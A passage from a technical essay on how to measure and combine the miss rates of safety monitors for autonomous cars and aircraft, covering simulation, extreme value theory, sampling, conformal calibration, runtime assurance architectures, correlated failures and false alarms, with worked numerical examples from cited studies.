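| Keep a safe distance | 910 | 1,200 | 0.0014 | 0.71 | 880 |
| Do not brake unnecessarily | 200 | 0 | 0.0028 | less than 0.0001 | 150 |
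| Do not hold up traffic | 360 | 0 | 0.0020 | less than 0.0001 | 470 |
| Do not drive faster than traffic on the left | 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 35 |

Importance sampling did very badly, and it erred in the dangerous direction by underestimating the probability of violations. In the version with fixed conditions, the simulated detector missed half of all obstacles and misplaced the rest. This was so different from the detector's real behaviour that the importance weights became almost meaningless. In the other version, a neural network learned which detector errors to simulate. As it learned, it produced more violations of the rule about holding up traffic, but these were increasingly unlikely, so the estimated probability of a violation fell.

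Splitting came close to the reference values for the three more common violations. It overestimated the rarest about sevenfold, but this comparison is weak because the reference for that rule comes from only about five violations and the splitting estimates varied enormously between repetitions. Innes and Ramamoorthy also found the method sensitive to the number of runs discarded at each stage. Discarding too many or too few could leave all the remaining runs with the same score, and the method could not continue.

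These figures describe how often the car breaks a rule. To find a monitor's miss rate, a team would add the monitor to the simulation and estimate the probability that a hazard occurs and the probability that it occurs without a timely alarm. The miss rate is the second probability divided by the first. Splitting needs extra caution here because many of the final runs are partial copies of the same few surviving runs, so 250 simulated hazards may provide far less information than 250 independent ones.

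The larger problem is the gap between the simulator and the road. Suppose the detector misses a vehicle in 1% of checks in the simulator but 2% on the road. A crash that needs two consecutive misses would then be four times as common on the road, and one that needs five would be 32 times as common. Running more simulations makes the estimate of the simulator's crash rate more precise but does not reduce this error. Comparing how often milder events, such as hard braking, occur in both can expose a bad simulator, but a simulator that matches the road on mild events may still be wrong about the rarest ones.

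Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that their model of perception errors may be inaccurate and that real traffic, unlike the simulated traffic, would react to the car. Their simulator adds errors directly to the positions of other vehicles instead of producing camera images or laser measurements, because most simulators cannot generate sufficiently realistic sensor data. This shortcut is sensible for testing how a car drives, but it cannot test a monitor that looks for glare or fog in an image.

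### From near misses to collisions

Data from real traffic avoids the gap between simulation and reality, and near misses are much more common than collisions. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate rare loads on structures, provides a way to extrapolate from near misses to collisions.

The team first needs a threat measure, a number that shows how close each situation came to a collision. It records the peaks and keeps those above a threshold u. For large enough values, the share of these peaks that exceed some higher value x approximately follows

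(1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Fitting this curve to the data gives the scale σ and the shape ξ. Evaluating the curve at the value of x where a collision becomes unavoidable gives the expected frequency of collisions. If ξ is negative, the curve reaches zero at x = u − σ/ξ, so under the model larger values of x are impossible.

Working with Chalmers University of Technology, Nilsson, Åsljung and Fredriksson (*TRUST-ME*, 2018) applied this to about 250,000 km of driving by human test drivers, mostly in Germany and Sweden. They used human drivers because crash statistics were available for comparison. According to German figures, a car causes a rear-end collision about once every 3.85 million km.

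They compared two threat measures. Time to collision is the number of seconds until impact if both vehicles keep the same acceleration. The brake threat number is the deceleration needed to avoid a collision, divided by the hardest braking available, which they took to be 9.82 metres per second squared. At a value of 1, full braking only just prevents a collision.

Suppose a car approaches a stopped vehicle at 20 metres per second from 40 metres away. The time to collision is 2 seconds, the driver has to brake at 5 metres per second squared, and the brake threat number is 0.51. In an ordinary approach to a queue of cars, at 5 metres per second from 10 metres away, the time to collision is also 2 seconds, but the brake threat number is only 0.13.

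The estimated collision rate depended heavily on the choice of measure. With the brake threat number, one version of the analysis estimated one collision every 3 million km (90% confidence interval 1.22 to 8.38 million), which is compatible with the crash statistics. With time to collision, the same drives implied that the cars would never have a rear-end collision, even at the pessimistic end of the confidence interval. Most of the shortest times to collision came from slow traffic, where drivers can stop easily, so they were a poor guide to serious crashes.

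The threshold also affected the estimate. The figure of 3 million km came from 5,429 peaks above 0.17, and on the fitted curve, about one in 65,000 such peaks reaches 1 or higher. Using only the 176 peaks above 0.337 gave a much longer distance between collisions, with a lower limit of 3.74 million km at 95% confidence. Nilsson and colleagues plausibly suggest that drivers behave differently once a situation becomes serious, and that trained, rested test drivers may crash less often than average. A new automated vehicle has no crash statistics to check the results against, so a team that had chosen time to collision might not realise that the answer "never" was wrong.

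If the assumptions hold, this method requires much less driving. To establish the limit of 3.74 million km by counting collisions alone, the team would have had to drive 11.2 million km without a collision, 45 times as far as it did.

The main assumption is that collisions are a more extreme version of the near misses in the data. Nilsson and colleagues warn that the method accounts only for causes that show up in the threat measure. Following too closely does, but a driver's heart attack or a sudden computer failure probably does not. The measure also misses any obstacle that the vehicle's sensors never detect, so the drive looks safe until the crash. The team checked the 600 most extreme peaks for each measure on video, which can remove false threats but cannot add those the sensors missed.

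A threat measure's predictions can also distort the estimate. In *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles*, Åsljung (2022) simulated cars cutting in ahead of an automated vehicle. A measure that assumed constant acceleration gave four times as many failures as one calculated afterwards from what the cars did. Åsljung also used threat measures to guide a form of splitting. The choice of measure mattered less there, probably because splitting uses only the order of the runs, while extreme value theory uses the values themselves. In *Learning from geometry-aware near-misses to real-time COR*, Anis, Zhou and Lord (2025) criticise existing models for oversimplifying how vehicles collide and use a two-dimensional time to collision. In aviation, Figuet, Monstein and colleagues (2023) combined extreme value theory with simulation to estimate the probability of mid-air collisions.

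None of these studies estimates a monitor's recall. In principle, a team could fit one curve to all near misses and another to those in which the monitor raised no timely alarm. If the first implied a collision every 3 million km and the second every 30 million km, the miss rate would be 10%. But the 90% interval in the Swedish study spans a factor of seven even with every near miss included, and the curve for missed events would be fitted to far less data.

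### Reviewing unflagged records by score

An airline with enough staff to review unflagged flights can look for the detector's actual misses. In the running example, reviewing 10,000 random unflagged flights would probably find none of the 20 misses. But the detector scores every flight, and those just below the alarm threshold are more likely than other unflagged flights to contain a hazard.

Lowering the threshold in that example produced 9,000 more alarms and caught 15 of the 20 misses. The airline does not know these numbers, but it can divide its unflagged flights at the same score and review the upper group more heavily:

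| Group | Flights | Actual misses | Flights reviewed | Weight of each miss found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 9,000 | 15 | 4,500 | 2 |
| All lower scores | 990,000 | 5 | 5,500 | 180 |

Statisticians call this stratified sampling. The weight is the number of flights in the group divided by the number reviewed from that group. Without the weight, the airline would treat the upper group as typical of all unflagged flights and greatly overestimate the number of misses.

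Suppose the pilots find eight misses in the upper group and none in the lower. The estimated total is 8 × 2 = 16 misses, and the estimated recall is 80 / 96, or 83%, close to the true 80%. With random sampling, the most likely result was no misses, which would have given an estimated recall of 100%.

But the guarantee has become weaker. By the rule of three, 5,500 reviews without a miss in the lower group are compatible with about 540 misses there. The lowest compatible recall is then around

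80 / (80 + 16 + 540) ≈ 13%

With purely random sampling it was 21%. The airline moved reviews away from the group it knew least about, so it can rule out less. The pilots also have about a 3% chance of finding one of the five misses in the lower group. That miss would count as 180, and the estimated recall would fall to 29%. The estimates are correct on average over many repetitions, but the airline does the review only once.

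The airline can claim much higher recall if it assumes that low-scoring flights contain hardly any hazards. That assumption is reasonable for a hazard that the detector measures poorly, such as a slightly unusual descent, but not for one that doesn't affect the score at all. A different detector's score would be a better guide to which flights to review, because it might be higher for flights with hazards that the first detector misses.

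### Comparing two detectors

A second detector also lets the airline estimate the total number of hazards without searching the unflagged flights. Biologists use the same method, capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose detector A finds 60 real hazards, detector B finds 50, and 40 are on both lists. If B's finds are a fair sample of all hazards, A's recall is the share of them that A also found, 40 out of 50, or 80%. The estimated total is

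60 × 50 / 40 = 75

The two detectors found 70 different hazards between them, so the estimate implies that both missed another five. The method takes little work because reviewers need to check only the alarms. Even if the assumption holds, 40 out of 50 is a result from a small sample, with a 95% confidence interval of about 66% to 90%.

The method assumes that B is as likely to find a hazard that A missed as one that A found. Detectors that use the same sensors or training data will often break this assumption. Suppose there were 100 hazards, of which A found 60 and B found 50. If the detectors were independent, they would have about 30 in common. If both are good at finding violent manoeuvres and poor at finding slow drifts, the overlap could easily be 40. The airline would then calculate A's recall as 40/50, or 80%, although the true figure is 60%.

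The method can also underestimate recall. If A and B specialise in different hazards and have only 20 finds in common, the estimated total is 150, and A's recall appears to be 40% when it is 60%. Something similar may have happened at the airline that Oehling and Barry studied, where 17 of the 22 real events found by the learned search were new to the airline. If the written rules had caught the other five, they caught 23% of the real events the search found. That probably underestimates their overall recall, because the search looked for unusual flights, which written rules are least likely to cover.

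With three or more detectors, the airline can check whether some pairs overlap more than expected. But comparing detectors cannot reveal how many hazards leave no trace in any of their data, as is the case with some gear cracks. Crew reports or physical inspections are a more useful second source than another model trained on the same recordings, as long as they do not find only the hazards that are also easy for the detector to catch.

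### Setting the threshold from known hazards

The methods so far take the monitor's threshold as given and estimate how many hazards it misses. Conformal calibration starts with an acceptable miss rate and finds a threshold to match. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, developed a version for warning systems in cars and robots. For a monitor whose score rises with danger, it works roughly like this:

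1. Collect n known hazards that the developers did not use for training.
2. Run the monitor on each and record its score.
3. Sort the scores and set the alarm threshold at the k-th lowest.
4. Raise an alarm whenever a new score reaches the threshold.

The monitor misses a new hazard only if its score is below the threshold. If the new hazard is of the same sort as the calibration hazards, its score is equally likely to take any place in the order of all n + 1 scores. Ignoring ties, the probability that it falls below the k-th lowest calibration score is therefore

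k / (n + 1)

With 99 hazards and the threshold set at the lowest of their scores, the team can state that the average miss rate is at most 1%. Luo and colleagues use the same reasoning to prove a general bound, which is slightly looser.

This is consistent with the requirement of 299 hazards for a miss rate below 1%, because the 1% here is an average over all the sets of 99 hazards that the team might have collected. The team collects only one set, which gives one threshold, and the miss rate of that threshold may be higher or lower than 1%.

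A threshold set at the lowest of the 99 scores misses more than 1% of hazards only if none of the 99 hazards is among the lowest-scoring 1% of all hazards. The probability of this is 0.99⁹⁹, or about 37%, so the team can be only about 63% confident that its deployed threshold meets the 1% limit. The probability that the miss rate exceeds 2% is 13.5%, and the probability that it exceeds 3% is about 5%.

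To be 95% confident that the deployed threshold misses at most 1% of hazards, the team needs enough hazards, n, that 0.99ⁿ is at most 0.05, which again means 299. The average miss rate is then 1/300, or 0.33%. Conformal calibration therefore doesn't reduce the number of hazards needed for that level of confidence in one particular monitor.

Luo and colleagues present the saving as much larger because they compare their method with a general statistical bound that requires a number of hazards proportional to 1/ε², where ε is the permitted miss rate. For a 1% miss rate at 95% confidence, that bound requires about 15,000 hazards. It is unnecessarily conservative for a test without misses, where the exact calculation gives 299. Their method needs 99, about a third of the exact figure, but provides a weaker guarantee.

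Whether the average is good enough depends on who relies on it. Luo and colleagues point out that an individual driver will rarely face more than one collision, so what matters is the chance of a warning on that occasion. A company with a large fleet has more reason to worry, because failures may be correlated. If it installs the same threshold in every car and that threshold happens to be a poor one, all of them will miss too many hazards.

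Luo and colleagues tested the method on recorded drives, using software that predicts where other vehicles will go. The system had to warn the driver if another vehicle was about to come too close. On the nuScenes data, with only 50 to 70 unsafe situations for calibration, the average miss rate over 100 random splits of the data stayed within the limit that the method guarantees. The system gave false alarms in well under 1% of safe situations.

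They also measured how much the miss rate varied between divisions of a second driving dataset, and describe the variance as very low. For a target miss rate of 6%, the variance was 0.0014, or a standard deviation of about 3.7 percentage points, which is more than half the target. Some of the variation probably comes from the limited number of hazards in each test set, but the result doesn't show that an individual threshold's miss rate stays close to its target.

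The guarantee holds even for a useless monitor. In a test with a robot that picks up objects, a monitor calibrated to a miss rate of at most 5% raised false alarms on 11% of the successful attempts. When the researchers replaced the monitor's score with random numbers, the miss rate stayed within the limit, but the false alarm rate rose to between 90% and 95%. Calibration can only move the threshold, so if the score does not separate hazards from safe situations, the monitor can meet the limit only by raising an alarm almost all the time.

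The method assumes that future hazards resemble the calibration hazards closely enough that swapping one for another would not change the statistics. A team may collect hazards much faster than they occur in ordinary traffic, because the threshold depends only on the hazards.

A change in the mix of hazards is more serious because it alters the miss rate, which voids the guarantee. A threshold calibrated on glare may miss far more than 1% of dust storms. Luo and colleagues suggest collecting a new calibration set when conditions change. This is practical if 50 hazards are enough, but somebody must first notice the change. They also suggest future work on guarantees for specific conditions, such as rain.

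The calibration set can also be unrepresentative from the start. If an airline uses hazards that its old detector found, they will tend to be easy ones with high scores. The new threshold will then be too high, and the airline will see no sign of this in the calibration data. If it uses planted or simulated hazards, the calculation will depend on the assumptions made in creating them.

### Which claims the methods support

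These methods work best together. For example, a team could use planted faults to test known weaknesses, then review a random sample of unflagged records for hazards that nobody thought to plant. Developers should include the assumptions in the table with any recall figure they publish.

| Method | Main assumption | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Planted faults | Planted faults resemble real ones | Recall on the planted kinds of fault |
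| Rare-event simulation | The simulator reproduces how hazards arise and how they appear to the monitor | Miss rate in the simulated scenarios |
| Extreme value theory | Collisions continue the pattern of near misses, and the threat measure reflects their causes | Approximate frequency of one type of collision, and possibly of those without an alarm |
| Stratified sampling | Reviewers recognise hazards, and few misses have low scores | Estimated recall on the fleet's own records, with a weak guarantee if the low scores are uncertain |
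| Capture-recapture | The detectors miss hazards independently | Estimated recall, which is too high if the detectors share blind spots |
| Conformal calibration, 99 hazards | Future hazards resemble the calibration set | Average miss rate of at most 1%, with 63% confidence in the deployed threshold |
| Conformal calibration, 299 hazards | Future hazards resemble the calibration set, and the calibration hazards are independent | Miss rate of at most 1% for the deployed threshold, with 95% confidence |

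## How much a monitor adds to the safety of the whole vehicle

A monitor's recall is not enough to determine how much safer the monitor makes the vehicle. An alarm prevents an accident only if the fallback works in time, and a monitor with high average recall can still miss most of a particular vehicle's failures.

### Handing over to a simpler controller

Engineers often pair a simpler controller they trust with one that performs well but is hard to verify. *Certified Control* (2021) gives the example of the Boeing 777. A complex controller flies the aircraft, and a second one, based on the control laws of the older 747, keeps it within the limits of the earlier design.

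The general form of this idea is the Simplex architecture, which people who work on automated vehicles also call "doer/checker". Engineers work out a recovery region, the set of states from which the simple controller can always regain control before anything unsafe happens. The complex controller operates freely inside that region, and the simple one takes over at the boundary. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes a version in which the software repeatedly calculates what would happen if the complex controller ran for one more short interval and the simple one then took over. If this could lead to an unsafe state, the simple controller takes over immediately.

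ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), usually known as F3269, turns the idea into requirements. ASTM is a standards organisation, and it wrote this standard mainly for drones. The complex controller can be anything that has not gone through aviation's usual development process, including a neural network. The designers surround it with four parts that they have to develop much more rigorously:

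- The input manager checks incoming data for range and consistency, so that the other parts receive only data they can rely on.
- The safety monitor detects that the aircraft is about to leave its safe state.
- The switch passes on commands from exactly one source at all times.
- The recovery function, which is the fallback, has a command ready whenever the monitor selects it and keeps the aircraft within its limits.

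A monitor and its fallback protect the aircraft only in the conditions D_M ∩ D_R, where D_M is the set of conditions in which the monitor can detect misbehaviour and D_R is the set in which the fallback can recover. For example, a monitor that detects fog perfectly adds no protection in fog if the fallback needs the same obscured camera.

ASTM also requires designers to account for every delay between the sensor reading and the end of the recovery. Its main example is a system on US Air Force F-16s that pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. The unverified controller is the pilot, who may be disoriented or incapacitated. The height needed is calculated like a car's stopping distance. If an aircraft is descending at 50 metres per second, it falls 25 metres during a half-second delay, and another 62.5 metres during a recovery that reduces the rate of descent by 20 metres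 per second every second. The total is 87.5 metres, so a monitor that acts at 80 metres above the ground would be too late.

The fallback also needs a safe state to reach. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that a car that loses all its sensors could slow down and stop. An aircraft in the air must keep flying, so its fallback must be able to fly it, but there are more options on the ground. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu) applied the ideas of F3269 to a neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. One rule raises an alarm if the aircraft's heading is more than 10 degrees off the runway's direction and does not return to within 8 degrees in about ten seconds. The fallback could then estimate the position from speed and heading, or stop the aircraft and contact a remote operator.

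Engineers disagree about whether they must verify the fallback in advance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one school that puts most of the verification effort into the fallback, monitor and switching logic, and another that assumes nothing about the fallback. Under the second approach, the software checks recovery plans during operation and keeps the latest one that passed, so the vehicle always has a safe plan to follow. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, proved that this can work. In one of their case studies, neural networks kept groups of F-16s from colliding even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. The fallback can therefore use learned components, but engineers still have to trust the software that checks its plans.

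### The failures that get past both parts

Let λ be the number of times per hour that the controller fails in a way that would cause an accident without the monitor. Let m be the share of these failures that the monitor and fallback do not stop in time. Over T hours the controller fails λT times and λTm of the failures get through, so

rate of unhandled failures = λ × m

A controller that fails once in 10,000 hours, with a monitor that misses 10% of its failures, leaves one unhandled failure in 100,000 hours.

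Testing the controller and the monitor separately can take fewer hours than testing the whole vehicle. By the rule of three, showing directly that accidents happen less than once in 100,000 hours takes about 300,000 hours without an accident. Showing that the controller fails less than once in 10,000 hours takes about 30,000 hours without a failure, and showing that the monitor misses less than 10% of hazards takes 29 hazards with no misses. The 29 hazards must be a fair sample of the failures that this controller actually has, because m is the monitor's miss rate on those failures only.

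An invented example shows what happens when a network's failures and its monitor's misses are not independent. A car spends 99% of its time in clear weather and 1% in fog. Its camera network fails in 0.1% of situations in clear weather and 50% in fog. The team tests the monitor separately by planting faults at random throughout ordinary driving, and finds that it misses 1% of them in clear weather and 80% in fog. Within each kind of weather, the network's failures and the monitor's misses are independent.

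The network's average failure rate is 0.6%, and the monitor's average miss rate is 1.8%. Multiplying them suggests that 0.01% of situations are dangerous and unhandled. The true share is

0.99 × 0.001 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.8 ≈ 0.4%

which is 37 times as high. Most of the planted faults were in clear weather, but 83% of the network's real failures happen in fog, where the monitor is also nearly useless. It misses 67% of the failures that matter.

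Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the general formula. For two parts A and B with average failure probabilities p_A and p_B,

P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

θ_A and θ_B are the probabilities that each part fails in a given situation. The covariance is positive if both parts tend to find the same situations difficult. In the fog example it contributes 0.39 of the 0.40 percentage points, so the simple product leaves out nearly all of the danger. The covariance is hard to estimate because that requires knowing how the two parts behave in the same rare situations. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) recommends that developers never assume independence and, where possible, estimate the correlation from experiments.

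Real camera systems show signs of this problem. *FuzzRisk* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) checks a car's object detector against a second program that estimates distances from the same camera. In ordinary scenes, the detector found 48% of nearby objects under the paper's matching rule, and the distance program found 37%. Artificial snow reduced these figures to 23% and 28%, and random noise reduced them to 21% and 24%. The paper does not report how often both programs missed the same object, which is the figure needed for a safety calculation. But the distance program clearly gets worse in the same conditions as the detector, when a check is most needed.

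### When a better controller makes the vehicle less safe

Retraining a controller changes which failures it has, so the conditional miss rate can change even if the monitor stays the same. Suppose the team retrains the controller that fails once in 10,000 hours. The table shows failures per million hours, using invented numbers.

| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Failures the monitor catches | 90 | 30 |
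| Failures the monitor misses | 10 | 20 |
| All controller failures | 100 | 50 |
| Conditional miss rate | 10% | 40% |
| Unhandled failures | 1 in 100,000 hours | 2 in 100,000 hours |

The vehicle has twice as many accidents even though the controller fails half as often. If the team had kept using the old 10% miss rate, it would have predicted one accident per 200,000 hours, a quarter of the true rate.

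A monitor's miss rate can rise without making the vehicle less safe. If retraining had only removed 50 of the failures that the monitor catches, the miss rate would have risen to 20%, but the monitor would still have missed the same ten failures. The vehicle became less safe because retraining also introduced ten new failures that the monitor misses. A team could look for such new failures by comparing the failures of the old and new versions one by one, if it has enough of them.

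Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, showed that the effect can occur in a simulation. They trained a neural network to drive a car through a virtual town and saved five versions of it during training. The monitor used a simulated laser sensor and hand-written rules to brake if the car was too close to an obstacle for its speed. They ran each version through 2,400 trips without the monitor, then replayed the same trips and let the monitor brake during the last two seconds before each crash.

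The table compares the second version with the fifth, which had more training. Crashes are per kilometre.

| Traffic | No monitor, version 2 | No monitor, version 5 | Crashes prevented, version 2 | Crashes prevented, version 5 | With monitor, version 2 | With monitor, version 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 | 0.29 | 76% | 57% | 0.120 | 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 | 0.32 | 73% | 54% | 0.130 | 0.147 |
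| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 | 0.51 | 75% | 60% | 0.173 | 0.204 |
| Twice as many of both | 0.74 | 0.55 | 74% | 60% | 0.192 | 0.220 |

Without the monitor, version 5 drove better than version 2 in all four kinds of traffic, but it crashed more often than version 2 when both had the monitor. In traffic with twice as many vehicles, version 5 caused 26% fewer crashes than version 2 without the monitor and 18% more with it. Measuring the monitor on version 2 and assuming it would work equally well on version 5 would have underestimated the average crash rate by 39%.

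The monitor used a different sensor from the network and no machine learning, so a separate sensor and hand-written rules do not protect against this effect. However, the simulated car drove very badly, crashing every two or three kilometres even in its better versions, and in normal traffic the difference with the monitor was only about 4%. Training still helped overall, as the monitored car's average crash rate fell from 0.26 per kilometre with version 1 to 0.17 with version 5. Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect exists and make no claim about how common it is in real cars. That remains unknown, as nobody appears to have published a similar test with a more mature car since.

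The result casts doubt on one of the main attractions of F3269. ASTM says the architecture lets designers upgrade the complex controller after certification with little further approval. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) describes a similar goal of letting the controller evolve without recertifying the vehicle. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers need to test the controller and monitor together after every change to the learned part, which is much more work. Which view is right depends on the kind of monitor the vehicle has.

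### A monitor simple enough to be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which it is valid to multiply two numbers. Their work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can shut down the reactor. The main system had about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought they could plausibly claim it had no faults. The other was hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults.

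They call a part perfect if it will never fail in a critical way, however long it operates. Nobody can be certain of this, so let p_B be the probability that the monitor is not perfect, and p_A the probability that the controller fails in a given situation. If the monitor is perfect, every failure gets caught. If it is not, assume the worst, that it misses every failure the controller has. Then

P(unhandled failure) ≤ p_A × p_B

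The multiplication works because p_B is about the monitor as a whole. Either its design contains a fault or it does not, and fog on a particular morning does not change that. The controller and monitor may still share sensors or other equipment, so for a vehicle in continuous operation Littlewood and Rushby add a term:

rate of unhandled failures ≤ M + F × P

The limit on the failure rate is the rate of failures due to shared equipment, plus the controller's own failure rate multiplied by the probability that the monitor is imperfect. For example, if shared equipment causes 1 failure in a million hours, the controller fails once in 10,000 hours, and the probability that the monitor is imperfect is 1%, the limit is 2 failures in a million hours.

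This formula also removes the problem with retraining, because it already assumes that an imperfect monitor misses everything. A new controller with different failures needs a new value for F, but P stays the same. So ASTM's promise of easy upgrades is reasonable when there is strong evidence that the monitor is perfect, as long as the new controller doesn't take the vehicle into conditions that the monitor and fallback don't cover.

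The evidence for a small P would be a precise specification of what the monitor must detect, a mathematical proof that the software meets it, and tests without any failures. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible. Assessors will also be unsure of their estimates, and Littlewood and Povyakalo, in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, account for this by adding the doubts together. If an assessor is 95% confident that p_A is below 1 in 10,000, and 90% confident that p_B is too, the total doubt is 15%, so the assessor can be 85% confident that the product is below 1 in 100 million.

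A learned monitor for camera images fails this test badly. A single missed failure in testing disproves the claim of perfection, and Dario and colleagues combined three monitors, which together missed more than half of the errors. P is then 1, so the formula gives M + F, with no credit for the monitor. Such a monitor may still prevent many accidents, but the team has to go back to measuring its conditional miss rate.

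A perfect test record would not be enough either. Engineers could prove that a program correctly calculates an image's brightness and compares it with a fitted limit. But brightness is only a rough sign of danger, and its reliability varies between situations. Littlewood and Rushby argue that this match between the monitored property and the real event can only be more or less reliable, so perfection does not apply to it. The same is true of many hand-written rules. A limit on bank angle comes much closer to qualifying, because exceeding the limit is itself the event to be avoided.

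### Can simple checks judge camera images?

One objection to relying only on simple checks is that they can't recognise things, and the failures people worry about most are failures to recognise something. Ferreira and colleagues point out that only machine learning can perform essential perception tasks in various autonomous systems. If engineers accept only monitors they can verify, these failures may have no monitor, even though one that caught half of them would be better than none.

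Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) take the stricter view in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. Classical safety engineering requires a near-complete understanding of how critical components behave, which they say is considered infeasible for machine learning. In *Models Are Central to AI Assurance*, also from 2024, they discuss using guards and several layers of defence to make a vehicle safe when nobody can assure the accuracy of its perception. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* raises the question of whether designers can find a region of operation that is safe, still lets the vehicle do its job, and is easier to describe and check than the learned component itself.

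For some hazards, the monitor's task can be simpler than the controller's. The monitor that Terrosi and colleagues used didn't have to distinguish pedestrians from lorries, because it braked for both. *Certified Control* describes another approach, which relies on the fact that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. The controller may use any learned software, but it has to give the monitor evidence that its next action is safe. The monitor, a program small enough for engineers to verify, then checks that evidence. The researchers tried this in simulation and on a small racing car, with laser distance data and with lane following by camera. Lane markings suit this approach because they have a regular shape. It is much harder to think of evidence that would let a simple program confirm that a dark patch on the road is a shadow and not a person.

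Where no such evidence exists, learning seems unavoidable. In *System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles*, Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues (2024) trained a network to judge whether a car's planned route is still safe after a perception failure and to suggest a better route if it isn't. The network runs 42 times a second, with a false negative rate of 8.5% and a false positive rate of 8.1%. The researchers made the training data mostly by deleting real road users from recorded scenes, so this is a test on planted faults. The network also needs a separate perception monitor to give the missing road user's rough location, so, like Antonante and colleagues' monitor, it can't help with a road user that nothing has detected.

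A sensible compromise is to use hand-written checks for the hazards they can handle, such as breaches of distance and speed limits, and learned monitors for the rest. The safety calculation should then credit the learned monitor only with the current controller's failures that it has caught.

### Harm from needless interventions

A false positive rate of 8.1% would be a serious problem in ordinary driving, where nearly every plan is safe. Terrosi and colleagues deliberately left this problem out of their analysis, in which the monitor could prevent crashes but not cause them. They do note that hard braking often leads to rear-end collisions in road tests of some automated vehicles.

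The effect is easy to add to the calculation:

accident rate = λ × m + (needless interventions per hour) × (chance that each causes an accident)

In the running example, the controller alone causes 10 accidents in 100,000 hours, and the monitor reduces this to 1. Suppose the monitor also brakes hard for no reason once every 100 hours, and one in 1,000 of these stops causes a collision. That adds 1 accident in 100,000 hours, and the monitor is still well worth having. If it brakes needlessly once every 10 hours, it adds 10 accidents, and the total of 11 is worse than having no monitor. (A rear-end collision may be less serious than the accident the monitor is there to prevent, so a fuller calculation would weight each by its severity.)

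The demands on the monitor are therefore stricter for false alarms than for misses. A miss matters only when the controller has failed, which is rare, but a false alarm can happen at any time. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that a 1 in 1,000 chance of imperfection is good enough for misses. They suggest the chance may have to be 1 in a million for false alarms with severe consequences, unless tests show that even an imperfect monitor would seldom raise one.

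Littlewood and Rushby describe how a monitor made an emergency worse on American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, in May 1997. The monitor checked data from one of the aircraft's electronic systems and treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. While the pilots were struggling to recover from a series of stalls, the aircraft really did roll that fast. The monitor triggered a reset, which blanked the main flight displays for a while. The software did what its designers had specified, so a proof of its correctness would not have helped.

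Suppressing false alarms can be dangerous too. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because their tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer managing the fuel issued the right commands, but a fault kept them from reaching the pumps. A separate monitor could warn of low fuel, but the warning computer discarded its warnings unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably did this to avoid false alarms. They argue that a check on how the fuel was distributed among the tanks would have given an earlier warning with few false alarms.

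Popov, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures*, built a probabilistic model of a car that moves between five states: normal driving, a recognised hazard, an overlooked hazard, a hazard recognised late, and a false alarm. Each state except normal driving can lead to an accident, with its own probability. They estimated how long hazards last from drone recordings of German motorways, counting a hazard whenever two cars would collide within five seconds under pessimistic assumptions about braking and acceleration. They found more than 16,000 hazards, with a fitted average length of about four seconds.

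Popov and colleagues concluded that perception systems and monitors must be very reliable, but can be allowed to fail more often than the car is allowed to crash, because most failures happen when there is no hazard. This is reassuring only if failures and hazards are not strongly linked. They acknowledge that overlooked hazards may be different from recognised ones and more difficult, but they did not explore that possibility.

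A needless go-around is the runway camera's equivalent of needless braking. It usually ends safely, but it uses fuel and requires another approach. If low sun or an unfamiliar runway caused the alarm, the next approach will probably set it off again. The three combined monitors that Dario and colleagues tested rejected 39% of the images that the detector had handled correctly, so going around after every rejected image would make landing almost impossible. Waiting for several rejections in a row would prevent many of these go-arounds, but it would use up height and time that the aircraft needs if the alarm is real.

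## Human review when the detector is imperfect

A pilot who can see the runway does not have to go around just because a camera monitor rejected an image. People can override many of a monitor's false alarms this way. Designers also rely on people to notice what the monitor misses, which is much harder.

### Three jobs

The driver or pilot in the vehicle has to take over at once when an alarm sounds, and often has to watch for hazards that set off no alarm. A remote assistant advises a driverless vehicle but does not drive it. An analyst reviews alarms from recorded flights or drives, usually days later.

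| Job | Time to respond | Can correct | Cannot correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver or pilot | Seconds | False alarms, and misses if the person is watching | Hazards that leave too little time to act |
| Remote assistant | Seconds to minutes, while the vehicle waits | Doubts that the vehicle reports | Hazards that raised no doubt in the vehicle's software |
| Analyst | Days | False alarms, and bad procedures that would affect later flights | Misses that nobody selects for review |

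Even an attentive driver can do little in response to an alert that comes immediately before impact, as Tesla's alerts did in some of the crashes NHTSA reviewed.

### Checking alarms or watching everything

In the running example, the detector flags 1,000 of 1,000,000 flights and catches 80 of the 100 hazards. Suppose review pilots check every alarm, recognise 90% of the real hazards and correctly dismiss 95% of the false alarms. They confirm 72 hazards, so the recall of the detector and the pilots together is

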